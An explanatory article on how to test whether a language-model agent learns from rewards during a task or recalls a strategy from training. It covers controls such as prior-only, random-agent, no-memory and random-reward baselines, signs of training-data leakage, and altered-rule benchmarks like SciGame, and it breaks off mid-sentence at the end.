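# Testing whether an AI agent learns during a task or recalls a strategy it already has

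## Two explanations for the same success

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, other software carries them out, and the results return to the model as text. Such agents browse websites, write and run code, and play games. Their weights, the numerical parameters that training sets, normally stay fixed while they work, yet an agent that fails at a task often succeeds a little later. The agent may have learned from its actions and rewards during the task, or it may have recalled a suitable strategy it acquired in training. The difference matters most when a task is unlike anything in the training data, because only an agent that learns can still improve there.

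Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, built a small text game that illustrates the problem. A locked chest blocks the exit of a room, and a key and a hammer lie beside it. The agent uses the key twice, and the game returns "nothing" both times. It then picks up the hammer, the chest gives way, and the agent leaves the room and collects a reward of 1.

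Under *retrieval*, the agent brought a routine from training, such as "give the likely tool two tries, then take the other one", and used it when it saw an obstacle with two tools. It didn't need to learn anything about this particular chest. Under *task identification*, training had covered both chests that a key opens and chests with a changed lock that only a hammer opens. The failures were evidence about which kind this was, and the agent already knew what to do with either. Under *in-context reinforcement learning*, nothing in training connected hammers with chests. The agent got no reward with the key, tried the other tool, and learned a new rule from the reward that followed. The winning move is still partly a guess on this account, and the learning shows only when the agent plays the same room again and uses the hammer first. Luck could also explain the success, because a player who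 picks a tool by tossing a coin will produce key, key, hammer one time in eight.

Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues know that task identification explains their own models' success, because they created all of the training data. It consists of 9 million games, played by a script, in which the key usually works but occasionally the lock has changed. Nobody knows the training data of an ordinary pre-trained model this well, so a tester has to infer the explanation from the model's behaviour.

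### How behaviour changes while the weights do not

In reinforcement learning, the *policy* is the rule that turns the agent's input into probabilities for its next action, and the *reward* is the number that the environment returns as a measure of success. An *attempt*, which many papers call an episode, is one play of a task from start to finish. The two tries with the key and the blow with the hammer together make up one attempt. A *run* is a series of attempts or tasks over which the agent keeps its history while its weights stay fixed, such as five plays of the same room with the record carried over.

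That record sits in the *context window*, the limited stretch of text that the model can take as input at one time. The *harness*, the software around the model, decides what goes into it. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) writes the usual procedure in one line:

$$C_{t+1} = C_t \oplus (a_t, o_t)$$

Here $C_t$ is the context at step $t$ (the instructions, the goal and the transcript so far), $a_t$ is the action, $o_t$ is the resulting observation, and $\oplus$ means appending the pair to the transcript. The model draws each action from $\pi(\cdot \mid C_t)$. The update doesn't involve the weights, so $\pi$ stays the same throughout a run and produces different actions because its input changes. A longer transcript does not guarantee better actions, though. The paper is about small models that repeat a call right after its failure appears in the transcript.

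Some harnesses also let the agent write notes that outlast the context window. In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), agents explored an island world. One failed to reach the island's highest point, discovered an hour later that it could gain height by placing rock, reached the top, and wrote the technique into its memory file. The researchers then gave 13 agents with 30 hours of experience one hour each in a fresh copy of the world, alongside 13 otherwise identical newcomers. Only the memory files could carry anything over. The researchers conclude that the agents did learn, but notes can also hurt performance. Two of the experienced agents built no tower above 4 blocks, lower than the shortest by any newcomer.

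### Where the idea came from

The idea predates language-model agents. Two groups published it in November 2016, using recurrent networks, which have a memory without any text because they pass internal activations from each step to the next. Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, drew a task at random, let the network attempt it several times, and then drew another. The network received its last action, the reward and a signal for the end of each attempt. Its activations carried over between attempts but were reset for each new task. Training maximised the total reward over all attempts at a task, so exploring early could help by increasing the reward in later attempts. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a history of the field, describes the result as slow learning in the weights and fast adaptation in the activations.

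In one experiment, the network had to find a target in a maze that stayed the same between attempts. Its average successful path in small mazes fell from 52.4 steps on the first attempt to 39.1 on the second, though occasionally it failed to return to the target and searched again. When the researchers allowed five attempts, the average path lengthened slightly, to 43.9 steps. The network had been trained with only two attempts per maze, which may be why it stopped improving after the second.

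In *Learning to reinforcement learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) tested their network with frozen weights on two-armed bandits, slot machines with two levers whose odds the player does not know. The network did well on machines it had never played. When they removed only the reward from its input, performance dropped to chance, so the improvement depended on the reward. Wang and colleagues also stress that training fits the learned procedure to its own family of tasks, so the network learns faster by using regularities that a general-purpose method would ignore.

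*A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Wang and colleagues, 2025) credits the term "in-context reinforcement learning" to Laskin and colleagues. They coined it in 2023, when they trained transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, on the recorded learning histories of other algorithms, a method called algorithm distillation. The survey also reports a more modest hypothesis about the success of earlier recurrent agents, which did well only on tasks close to those they were trained on. These agents may have worked out which training task the new one most resembled and then acted as if they were in it, which is called task identification. Moeini and colleagues consider it an open problem why later systems generalise further.

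### Recognising a task and learning one

Researchers have studied the same question in a simpler setting, where a language model reads a few worked examples and then answers a new case. *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) separates *task recognition*, where the model uses the examples only to identify a familiar task, from *task learning*, where it learns a new mapping from inputs to labels. The researchers compared three kinds of labels. In the first condition, the labels were correct. In the second, they were random, so a glowing film review might be labeled negative. A model could still tell that the task was sentiment classification, but it could learn nothing useful from how reviews and labels were paired. In the third, the researchers removed the task description and replaced the labels with arbitrary numbers, letters or symbols, reassigned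 for every prompt, so a model could succeed only by using the pairs.

Across 16 datasets and three model families, accuracy with random labels stayed well above chance and barely changed with model size or number of examples. Even the smallest GPT-3 model, with eight examples, beat guessing by around 10 points. Accuracy with arbitrary labels was poor in small models and rose steeply with both size and examples. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with arbitrary labels as with correct ones, although accuracy rose less steeply on harder tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. These models are old, but the same design can be used to test agents, because renaming an agent's tools has much the same effect as replacing the labels. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) later found in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* that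 the two abilities compete during pre-training, and that stronger competition is associated with worse in-context performance.

Pan and colleagues' definition of task recognition does not fully fit agents, because it ignores which input goes with which label. An agent that uses its rewards to recognize a known task relies on which action led to which outcome, so a test of this design could misclassify that recognition as learning. They acknowledge in their limitations that a model might match the arbitrary labels to patterns it already has from pre-training, which would be an advanced form of task recognition.

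### Known tasks and new rules

Probability theory makes the distinction more exact. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, suppose that each training document follows a hidden concept, such as the format of a short biography, in which a nationality comes after a name. A model that has absorbed the training data answers a prompt by averaging over these concepts:

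$$p(\text{output} \mid \text{prompt}) = \int p(\text{output} \mid c, \text{prompt})\; p(c \mid \text{prompt})\; dc$$

Each further example shifts the weight $p(c \mid \text{prompt})$ towards the concept $c$ that best explains the examples. If the concepts differ enough, the right one ends up with nearly all the weight. The proof assumes that the right concept is in the family that training covered. More recent work, such as *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), keeps the view that the model learns concepts in pre-training and prompts then evoke them.

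The chest shows the arithmetic. Suppose that 5% of locks have changed, and that the key fails by bad luck 20% of the time on a normal one. Writing $\nu$ for the share of changed locks, the probability after $k$ failures that this lock has changed is

$$\pi(k) = \frac{\nu}{\nu + (1-\nu)\,0.2^k}$$

The probability $\pi$ that the hammer works rises from 5% to 21% after one failure, 57% after two and 87% after three. With one move left, the key works with probability $0.8(1-\pi)$, so the hammer becomes the better choice once $\pi$ passes about 0.44, which happens after the second failure. The models that Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues trained on these games, before any further training by reward, put 22% of their probability on the hammer after one failure and 56% after two. With fixed weights, the models followed the evidence almost perfectly, but they used only rules that training had supplied.

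If $\nu$ is zero, the formula gives zero after any number of failures, because Bayesian updating cannot raise a probability that starts at zero. An agent that still came to use the hammer reliably would have acquired a rule from outside its set of known tasks, which is the clearest case of learning.

In practice the distinction is a matter of degree, as the same formula shows. If one lock in a thousand has been changed, the probability that this one has is 2% after two failures and 38% after four, and it passes the threshold only after the fifth. A tester who stopped after four would see the agent still trying the key and might conclude that it didn't know locks could be changed, when it only considered a change unlikely and needed more evidence.

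The set of known tasks can also be so broad that identifying one amounts to learning. Duan and colleagues trained their network on slot machines ("bandits") whose chance of paying out could be anything from 0 to 1. A new machine belongs to that family even though the network was never trained on its exact odds, and estimating those odds from the payouts is both task identification and standard reinforcement learning. A language model may likewise have a very general concept, such as "one of these tools works; find out which", that covers every new pair of tool and obstacle. So it helps to ask how much of the solution came from training and how much had to come from experience.

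### What each explanation predicts

The two explanations predict different results when a tester changes the task. The predictions below are for idealised agents that either only learn during the task or only recall a strategy, but a real agent may do both.

| What the tester measures or changes | Retrieval | Task identification | In-context reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-attempt score | High; later attempts add little | Middling; jumps once a few outcomes tell the known tasks apart | Low; climbs as experience accumulates |
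| Changed rules | Falls and stays low | Recovers if the new rules match another known task | Recovers even if training never covered the new rules |
| Reversed reward | Agent keeps choosing the action that used to pay | Abrupt switch, if reversals are among the known tasks | Switch once new outcomes outweigh old ones |
| Renamed tools | Falls if the names triggered the strategy | Recovers once outcomes show which known tool is behind each name | Recovers even for tools with no known counterpart |
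| Erased memory between attempts | No effect | Gains across attempts disappear | Gains across attempts disappear |

If erasing an agent's memory removes a gain, that is evidence against retrieval, but it cannot distinguish identification from learning. Changing the rules can distinguish them if the tester has good reason to think the new rules are unlike anything in training. A high first-attempt score is weaker evidence for retrieval when the attempt is long, because the agent may have learned during it. Failure under changed rules is also ambiguous, because an agent that can learn may need more contrary evidence than the test provides.

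An agent given several tries can also succeed more often by chance, without learning from earlier ones. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) includes a comparison agent that kept no record of earlier tries. This agent solved 52.0% of Minesweeper boards on one try and 55.1% within three.

### The limit of behavioural evidence

Behaviour can rule out some explanations, but different internal computations can produce the same behaviour. Fang and Rajan (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, trained a small transformer to find rewards in new mazes from a record of earlier exploration, and examined its internal activity. In square grids, it performed close to the maximum after a single encounter with the reward. When shown only a roundabout route, it took a shorter one in over 60% of test simulations, compared with 2% expected by chance. These shorter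 routes often crossed squares that were not in the record.

Textbooks describe two main explanations for such behaviour. A model-free learner gradually updates an estimate of how much reward each action brings, while a model-based learner builds a map of the environment and uses it to plan. Fang and Rajan found that this network's method matched neither description, although its shortcuts suggest planning on a map. While reading the record, the network stored intermediate results alongside its memories of individual steps, and it later used those results to choose actions. A tester who saw only the scores would have correctly concluded that the network learned the maze from experience, but would probably have misidentified its method.

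## Measuring what the agent knows before it has any experience

A rising score is evidence of learning only if the tester knows how well the agent performed at the start and what else could have raised the score. Testers therefore run the same agent several times, withhold a different source of information each time, and compare the results.

### Four controls

The *prior-only baseline* is the agent's score before it has interacted with the environment. It measures what the agent can do with only its training and the instructions. In a game of one or two moves, the first attempt gives this score almost directly. In a long game, the agent can learn during the first attempt, so the tester can either score the first move alone or ask for a complete plan in advance and carry it out without showing the agent any results. The baseline needs to use the same instructions and harness as the main run,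 because the instructions and harness can both contain knowledge about the task.

A *random agent* chooses its actions at random, so its score shows how much of a result takes no skill. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (Six, Panse and colleagues, 2026) includes one in its tests on nine small games. On the easiest version of Minesweeper, the random agent never won but scored 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, because safe clicks earn points even in a lost game. Without the random agent for comparison, a reader might take a score of 0.21 as a sign of some ability.

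The *no-memory control* gives the agent the same number of attempts but erases the record of earlier ones. It tests whether repetition alone explains a gain. Every attempt is now a first attempt, so the average score should stay flat, while the best score so far still rises by chance. If one try succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ independent tries is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

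The last control keeps the full record but replaces the reward with random numbers or a constant, so it carries no information. The agent still sees what its actions did. If it improves as much as it did with the real reward, the reward did not cause the improvement. The agent may have learned from its observations, for instance by mapping a maze, or it may have judged its own moves using knowledge from training.

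Random rewards can mislead the agent because they sometimes mark a fatal move as a success. A constant reward favours no action over another, but if it is always zero, the agent may treat it as repeated failure and move away from a strategy that works. Testers with enough resources should run both, since the two have different flaws.

### Dividing up a gain

The following numbers are invented. An agent plays a novel game many times, and the tester compares its score at the end with its score on the first attempt. With the full history, the score rises by 35 points. With random rewards it rises by 10, and with memory erased by 3. Subtraction gives each source a share:

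$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{informative reward} &= 35 - 10 = 25\\
\text{observation without informative reward} &= 10 - 3 = 7\\
\text{repetition} &= 3
\end{aligned}
$$

These shares divide only the improvement after the first attempt. If a random agent scores 5, the first attempt scored 50 and the final score is 85, another 45 points of that final score come from what the agent knew at the start, provided the first attempt was too short for the agent to learn much during it.

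The subtraction assumes that each source adds the same number of points whether or not the others are present, which is often false. Suppose the tester adds a run with true rewards in which the agent cannot see what its actions did, and the score rises by only 5 points. If the effects added up, it would have risen by 28, the 3 from repetition plus the 25 from reward. Reward therefore adds 2 points by itself and 25 when observations are available, so the other 23 points come from the combination. An agent can do little with the knowledge that it won if it cannot tell where it was. The tester can safely conclude that 25 of the points depend on informative rewards, but not that reward alone supplied them.

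Misleading rewards can also distort the shares. If the false rewards lowered the agent's score by 6 points, a control without this effect would have shown a rise of 16 points instead of 10. Reward would then account for 19 points and observation for 13.

### Rewards in a number puzzle

*Reward Is Enough* (Song, Moeini and colleagues, 2025) tests whether ordinary language models improve when they see only their earlier answers and a numerical score for each. The method is called ICRL (in-context reinforcement learning) prompting. In each round, the model receives the task and the record of scored answers, then writes a new answer. The instructions alternate between asking for an answer different from all earlier ones and asking for the best answer in light of the highest-scoring ones. In a second version, the model chooses between the two.

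One task was the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote the answers and, with a different prompt, scored each step from 0 to 3 by how likely the remaining numbers were to reach 24. After 50 rounds, the alternating version had solved 90% of the puzzles at least once, and the version that chose for itself had solved 84%. The model solved 6% when it gave a single answer with no feedback.

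Song and colleagues also ran Best-of-N, in effect a no-memory control, in which the model answers repeatedly without seeing its earlier answers. They used the true solution to select the correct answers, and Best-of-N solved 49%. Repetition therefore accounts for 43 of the 84 percentage points between a single answer and the full method, and the record and instructions together account for the other 41.

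If every puzzle had a 6% chance of being solved on each try, 50 tries would solve 95% of them. The real figure is about half that, presumably because the model has a fair chance on some puzzles and almost none on others. A tester therefore has to run the no-memory control rather than calculate its result from the average success rate.

To isolate the effect of the reward, Song and colleagues set every reward to zero in one run. In another, they removed the rewards and asked only for answers unlike the earlier ones. Performance dropped without the reward, and the second run did much worse than the full method even when they counted only the best result so far. They conclude that the model does more than produce varied answers until one happens to work. Performance also fell when the record held only the last three rounds. They report these comparisons as curves, so the gain does not divide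 neatly into points as it does in the invented example.

The reward clearly helped, but in this task it added no outside information. GPT-4.1 already knew enough to judge a step, and the scores let it use that knowledge when it wrote the next answer. The rules of arithmetic were also familiar, and the Game of 24 is a well-known puzzle. The result shows that a model can use a reward to search better among things it already knows how to do, but it is weak evidence that the model can learn an unfamiliar rule.

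The same doubt applies to the mathematics tests, which used problems from two American competitions, AIME and HMMT. The open model Qwen3-32B solved 22.5% of the AIME problems unaided and 46.7% with ICRL prompting. Self-Refine, in which the model criticises its own answer and receives no reward, reached 43.3%, a difference of one problem in 30. With the model's reasoning mode on, Self-Refine led by 83.3% to 80.0%. On HMMT, ICRL prompting had a larger lead without the reasoning mode, 33.3% to 16.7%. Such competition problems are common in training data, and Self-Refine achieved much of the AIME improvement without a numerical reward.

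Song and colleagues ran a smaller but more convincing experiment. They asked a model to write the abstracts of papers published after its training data ended, and gave it only a score for each try. The overlap with the real abstracts kept rising over 200 rounds, while the overlap from Best-of-N and Reflexion, another method based on verbal self-criticism, soon levelled off. The model couldn't have memorised these abstracts, so the improvement must have come from the scores. But its method of using the scores, such as keeping the phrases that scored well and varying the rest, could still have come from training.

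### Rewards in three simple games

In *PARL*, Menchaca Resendiz and Klinger (2025) ran the reward control and the no-memory control side by side. Their agent, GPT-4o as of October 2024, played three standard reinforcement learning games. In Blackjack, the agent gains 1 point for a win and loses 1 for a loss. In Frozen Lake, it has to cross a grid of ice without falling into a hole, and it gains 1 point only for reaching the far corner. In Taxi, it has to pick up and deliver a passenger, and it loses 1 point per step and 10 for an illegal pick-up or drop-off.

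The agent first played each game 100 times while the record built up in its prompt. The researchers then measured its average reward over 100 further attempts. In the second condition, they replaced each reward in the record with a random draw from the game's possible rewards. In the third, the agent saw only the current attempt.

| Condition | Blackjack | Frozen Lake | Taxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 0.20 | 0.66 | −696.6 |
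| History with random rewards | −0.12 | 0 | −807.5 |
| No history | −0.07 | 0 | −568.9 |

Frozen Lake gives the clearest result. The agent reached the goal in about two-thirds of attempts when its history showed the true rewards, but never when it had no history or when the rewards were random. Repetition cannot explain this difference. However, the random rewards were badly misleading, because about half of the recorded steps would have shown a reward of 1, including steps into a hole, while the real game gives a reward only at the goal. The drop from 0.66 to 0 therefore combines the loss of useful rewards with the harm from false ones. A run with constant rewards would have helped to separate the two effects.

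The Blackjack result is weaker. Single hands vary so much that an average over 100 of them has a standard error of about 0.09, and the gap of 0.27 between full history and no history is only about twice its own standard error. Blackjack also favours the dealer, so an average profit of 0.20 per hand probably includes some luck. (The paper's text gives −0.09 in one place and −0.7 in another for the agent without history, where the table has −0.07.)

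In Taxi, the agent did worse with a true record than with none. Menchaca Resendiz and Klinger suggest that a long record adds noise. An agent that only drove around until time ran out would have scored −100, the same score that three conventional reinforcement-learning agents got after much longer training. The no-history condition is a poor measure of prior knowledge in this game because an attempt lasts up to 100 steps, so the agent can gather plenty of experience within one. A hand of Blackjack, by contrast, lasts fewer than two moves on average.

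GPT-4o was probably familiar with all three games. Without any history, it played Blackjack almost as well as the conventional agents, which averaged between −0.04 and 0.04 after 100,000 games, so it had little left to learn. Menchaca Resendiz and Klinger attribute this early performance to its knowledge of card games. Frozen Lake is widely used in tutorials and its standard map is public, but GPT-4o evidently could not use this to find a safe route without experience. If the researchers used the standard map, the agent may have learned the route from its rewards, or its falls may have helped it recognise a map it had seen before. Recognising the map would be task identification, which would be much less likely if each run used a new random map.

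The harness supplied knowledge as well. Frozen Lake reports the agent's position as a single number, such as 6, which a script converted into a row and column on the 4×4 grid. With the script, the agent's average training reward reached 1 after 32 attempts, compared with only 0.55 at the end of training without it. Every run in the table used the script, so the comparison between conditions is fair, but part of the agent's success depends on this human-written conversion.

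GPT-4o and the conventional agents may not have faced the same conditions in Frozen Lake, which casts doubt on the comparison between them. The conventional agents needed about 35 moves per attempt for nearly the same success rate, while GPT-4o needed 6.4, barely more than the shortest possible route. The ice is supposed to be slippery and to push the player off course at random. If it was slippery enough that trained agents needed 35 moves, a direct crossing would rarely have worked.

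### One proposal against the full procedure

Six and colleagues checked for recall in Pinductor, a system that writes down what it has learned as a computer program. They used partially observable games, where the agent sees only part of the situation at any time. A language model, Qwen 3.6 Plus, receives a description of the game and a few recorded attempts, then writes a program that specifies how the game starts, what each action does, what the agent sees and what earns a reward. A separate planner uses the program to choose actions. Pinductor scores each program by how well it predicts the recorded observations and returns the errors to the language model for revision. It revises the program again after playing.

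To measure what the model already knew, the researchers tested a single proposal without revising it. In Lava, where the agent has to find the one gap in a wall of lava, the agent won 8% of attempts with a single proposal and 83% with the full procedure. In Four Rooms, a navigation task, the win rate rose from 5% to 80%. In Block, where a gripper sorts six numbered blocks into a tower, it rose only from 49% to 60%. The researchers interpret these results as showing that the model proposes rules from prior knowledge and uses the data to choose between them.

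The prompt for the single proposal already contains the recorded attempts, though, so this baseline doesn't isolate prior knowledge. It shows what a first reading of the data adds to prior knowledge. The full procedure adds revision and play, and it also chooses among several candidate programs, while a single program that crashes scores zero. Some of the gain may therefore come from having more tries. Generating the same number of programs without showing the agent any errors, and choosing among them by the same score, would measure that part.

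Six and colleagues also measured the knowledge directly by comparing each program with the real rules in every possible situation. In Four Rooms, 40 of 49 single proposals had the rules for actions, observations and rewards exactly right, so the rise to 80% can't mainly reflect learning those rules. Single proposals still won only 5% of attempts, which the researchers blame on the planner and the way the system tracks what it cannot see. But hand-written correct programs won 80% with the same planner, so the single proposals probably lacked something else, perhaps a good account of where the agent and goal can start. In Lava, only 5 of 50 single proposals had the rules exactly right, and revision did more to correct the rules than in Four Rooms.

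Performance in Lava also depended heavily on the description, which told the model that a column of lava crossed the grid with exactly one gap. With the description, the full procedure earned an average reward of 0.59. When the researchers removed it, the procedure earned no reward in nine attempts, so the recorded attempts helped the model only when it had also been told about its environment.

In Block, the recorded attempts happen never to show the gripper pushing against the end of its row. The data therefore fit both a rule that the gripper stays where it is and a rule that it reappears at the other end, and the description does not specify which is correct. After revision on the recorded data, eight of ten runs had the correct rule, that the gripper stays where it is. Six and colleagues point out that this is no evidence of learning, because the model may already favour that rule. A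 tester can create such gaps deliberately. If an agent repeatedly gives the correct answer to a question that cannot be settled from the data, the answer must come from its prior knowledge.

### Signs of leakage from training

*Leakage* means that test material, or something very close to it, was in the training data. It raises the prior-only baseline and can make an agent look like a fast learner when it only has to recognise the task. Testers who cannot search the training data check whether the agent acts on knowledge that neither the instructions nor the environment supplied.

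The first two versions of the ARC-AGI benchmark consist of puzzles on coloured grids, which models receive as arrays of digits. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), whose organisation runs the benchmarks, report in *ARC Prize 2025* that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think wrote in its reasoning while solving one: "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid." These are the colours that ARC-AGI assigns to 3 and 6, but the prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor any colours. Nothing in the digits implies these colours, so the model must have encountered the code in training.

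Chollet and colleagues conclude that ARC data is well represented in the model, but they cannot tell whether that happened by accident or on purpose, or how much it raised the score. The colour code has been public for years, and a model that knows it may still have to work out each puzzle. The model's knowledge of the code therefore proves that it was familiar with the format, but not that it already knew the answers.

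Six and colleagues found a similar sign in navigation games from a public library called MiniGrid. When they replaced the names of environments and objects with uninformative labels, the model's output still mentioned MiniGrid in 48 of 50 runs. They caution that these mentions do not show that the model relied on what it knew, and the surrounding code may have revealed the library. A model can also use what it remembers without naming the source, so a lack of mentions would be little evidence that it was not relying on memory.

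A private test set is the usual defence, and ARC-AGI-1 and 2 both had one. It stops a model from memorising the exact questions, but it fails if the private questions closely resemble the public ones. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026) explains in *ARC-AGI-3* that a developer can have a model invent and solve more puzzles in the style of the public ones, check the solutions automatically, and train the model on the reasoning that worked. Repeating this millions of times covers the space of possible puzzles so densely that any private puzzle is close to one from training. The model then has little to learn during the test, even though it has never seen the exact questions.

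The foundation's remedy is to make the private tasks differ in kind from the public ones, as it has tried to do in its newest benchmark. Using material that appeared after a model's training ended is not enough. A problem from next year's AIME will be new to every current model, but it will be the same sort of problem as in earlier years.

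## Changing the rules of the environment

A tester can create a task that training did not cover by changing a rule of a familiar one. How much the tester can conclude from the agent's success or failure depends on the kind of change.

### Three kinds of change

Suppose the tester replaces the locked chest with a crate and the key with a crowbar, and the more obvious tool still works. The task now has a *new surface* but the old rule. An agent that succeeds has a strategy that does not depend on the words "chest" and "key", but it may still have recalled that strategy from training. If it fails, the old words probably triggered the strategy, unless the new description is harder to follow. Renaming an agent's tools is the same kind of change.

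The tester could instead add an *unfamiliar rule*, about which the agent has no expectation. For example, the chest might have three unmarked buttons, one of which opens it. The agent's prior knowledge gives it no reason to prefer any button, so it should do no better than chance at first. Any later improvement must come from experience, even if the agent searches using a general routine from training. If the agent fails, it did not learn the rule in the time it had, but this is not evidence of recall.

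*Counterfactual dynamics* are rules of the environment that contradict what the agent expects. For example, a chest might open only after the agent puts down the key. An agent that relies on prior knowledge may then do worse than one that acts at random. If the agent comes to succeed reliably, it must have relied on its experience over its expectations, which is strong evidence against retrieval. If it fails, it may have kept to the old rule, needed more evidence, or found the new rule but been unable to act on it. Its mistakes help distinguish these cases, because an agent that relies on recall keeps making the move that fits the old rule.

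Hiding the rules of a known game makes none of these changes. In *Cogito, Ergo Ludo*, Wang, Wu and Xu (2025) withheld the rules of Minesweeper, Frozen Lake and Sokoban from a small language model, which wrote its own rulebook between games. Its success rate in Minesweeper reached 54%, compared with 26% for a baseline that received the rules. But all three are standard games, and the model may have recognised them from their boards and actions. The researchers also trained the model's weights on the outcomes during the study, so the improvement does not show what a model with fixed weights can learn.

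### Stating the new rule or hiding it

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu and colleagues, 2023) is the template for tests with altered tasks. It pairs ordinary tasks with versions that need the same kind of reasoning under a different assumption. For example, 27 + 62 is 89 in base 10 but 100 in base 9. According to *A Survey of Reasoning with Foundation Models* (2023), the researchers tested GPT-4, Claude and PaLM-2 on 11 such tasks. The models usually beat chance on the altered versions, so they had some general ability. But they did substantially worse than on the ordinary versions, so they also relied on procedures tied to the familiar case.

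Wu and colleagues added a *comprehension check*, an easy question about the altered condition, such as which number follows 18 in base 9. GPT-4 usually passed these checks. A model that passes the check and fails the task understands the change but cannot apply it well.

In those tasks the prompt stated the new assumption, but an agent usually has to discover the new rule. It can therefore fail because it did not find the rule or because it could not use it. A tester can separate these causes with a *told-rule control*, which means stating the altered rule in the instructions and measuring the score again. If the agent still fails, the tester can conclude little about learning from its failure when the rule was hidden. AutumnBench, from *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025), makes a related comparison between a baseline agent that has access to the environment's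 true program and humans and models that explore the environment before a test.

### Real and altered scientific laws

*SCIGAME* (Zhao, He et al., 2026) turns 44 scientific relations into pairs of simulated laboratories. Both laboratories in a pair have the same controls and readings, but one follows the original law and the other an altered version. For example, the period of a real pendulum does not depend on the mass of its bob, but in the altered laboratory it does. Twenty of the laws are historical, such as Ohm's law and the law of the pendulum. The other 24 come from papers published between 30 April and 15 September 2026, after the models' reported training cutoffs.

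The agent submits a formula, and the researchers test its predictions on settings the agent has not seen. They use three protocols. Under *Prior-only*, the agent receives no observations. Under *Fixed*, it receives four observations the researchers chose in advance. Under *Adaptive*, it chooses its own experiments until its confidence in one hypothesis passes a threshold. The agent earns no reward from its experiments, so SciGame measures how well it learns the dynamics but not whether it can learn from reward.

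A formula passes the weak standard if all its predictions fall within a set tolerance. To pass the strict standard, it must also match the true expression exactly. The researchers tested nine models three times on each task. Five came from OpenAI (GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Luna, Terra and Sol, and GPT-6 Astra), and the others were Qwen3.6 Plus, Qwen3.7 Plus, DeepSeek-V4 Flash and K2-Horizon. The table gives Astra's success rates when it had no candidate formulas to choose from, a setting called *Discovery*.

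| Laws | Standard | Prior-only | Fixed | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical, original | Weak | 56.7% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| | Strict | 36.7% | 66.7% | 63.3% |
| Historical, altered | Weak | 0% | 20.0% | 95.0% |
| | Strict | 0% | 0% | 1.7% |
| Recent, original | Weak | 23.6% | 90.3% | 100.0% |
| | Strict | 0% | 20.8% | 19.4% |
| Recent, altered | Weak | 0% | 41.7% | 98.6% |
| | Strict | 0% | 9.7% | 16.7% |

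Zhao and colleagues emphasise the strict results under Fixed. They report that the nine models average 58.6% on the original historical laws and zero on the altered ones. Every model did score zero on the altered laws, but the individual models' scores on the original laws average 52.4%. For the recent laws, they report averages of 21.3% on the originals and 8.9% on the altered versions, while the individual scores average 17.0% and 8.6%. With either set of averages, the models do better on the original laws. Zhao and colleagues suggest that familiar laws may keep the models from accepting the altered ones.

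Without observations, no model found any altered law in the Discovery setting, so prior knowledge alone was not enough. When the models could choose their own experiments, Astra predicted 95% of the altered historical laws within tolerance, GPT-5.5 predicted 85.0%, and GPT-5.6 Sol predicted 63.3%. These three models could learn to predict laws that contradict the textbooks. The four models from other developers reached at most 8.3%.

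The strict standard also favors recall on the original historical laws. Astra wrote the exact formula for 36.7% of them before it had any data. No model could do this for the recent laws. On those, Astra's strict scores under Adaptive were 19.4% for the originals and 16.7% for the altered versions, a difference of two attempts out of 72. The large gap on the historical laws may therefore arise mostly because memory helps with the originals, rather than because it hurts on the altered versions. However, the researchers altered the two collections by different methods, so the comparison is not conclusive.

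When an agent chooses its own experiments, its score can also fall for reasons unrelated to learning. Qwen3.6 Plus picked the correct historical law from two candidates in 41.7% of attempts without data, but in only 1.7% under Adaptive. It is very unlikely to have forgotten the law. SciGame counts a submission as a failure if it breaks the rule about when to stop experimenting, so the agent may have had trouble with the procedure.

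### Matching the difficulty

A drop from the original law to the altered one shows reliance on recall only if the two are equally hard for a learner who knows neither. In SciGame they often are not. The pendulum has three settings: length $L$, mass $m$ and release angle $\theta$. A learner without any knowledge of pendulums might assume that the period $T$ is a constant $c$ times a power of each, which gives

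$$\log T = \log c + a\log L + b\log m + d\log\theta$$

Four well-chosen observations determine the four unknowns in this equation. For the real pendulum, $a$ is 0.5 and $b$ and $d$ are zero. If the tester changed only $b$, from 0 to 0.25, the altered pendulum would be exactly as hard for this learner as the real one.

SciGame's list of changes for the pendulum also includes a further power of 1.20 and an interaction between length and mass. The paper describes one altered laboratory per law, so presumably all three changes apply together. The strength of the interaction is then a fifth unknown, which four observations cannot determine. Zhao and colleagues remark that four observations suffice for many original laws but not for the altered ones. Astra's rise from 20% to 95% when it could run more experiments also suggests that much of the drop under Fixed came from a shortage of data. The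 position of the observations matters too, because for several of the recent laws the original and altered versions agree at both ends of the permitted range, and only a measurement in between can reveal the change.

SciGame's *Identification* setting makes a fairer comparison because the agent receives both formulas and has only to decide which one applies. The researchers combine the original formula $g$ and the altered formula $g'$ with a hidden switch $s$, which is either 0 or 1:

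$$G(x;s) = (1-s)\,g(x) + s\,g'(x)$$

One experiment is usually enough to find $s$. With the four preset observations on historical laws, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra passed the weak standard in every attempt, on both original and altered versions. GPT-5.6 Luna fell from 95.0% on the originals to 45.0% on the altered versions, and DeepSeek-V4 Flash fell from 96.7% to 58.3%. Because the models were given both kinds of law, these drops are better evidence that familiar laws hold weaker models back. Some errors could still come from copying the longer altered formula. Success here is also task identification by design, since the agent chooses between two rules it already has.

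A general way to match difficulty is to calculate how many observations an *ideal learner* would need. The tester lists the rules that could hold and gives them equal probability, so that the familiar one has no head start. After $n$ actions with results $o_1,\dots,o_n$, the same Bayesian updating as for the chest gives rule $r$ the probability

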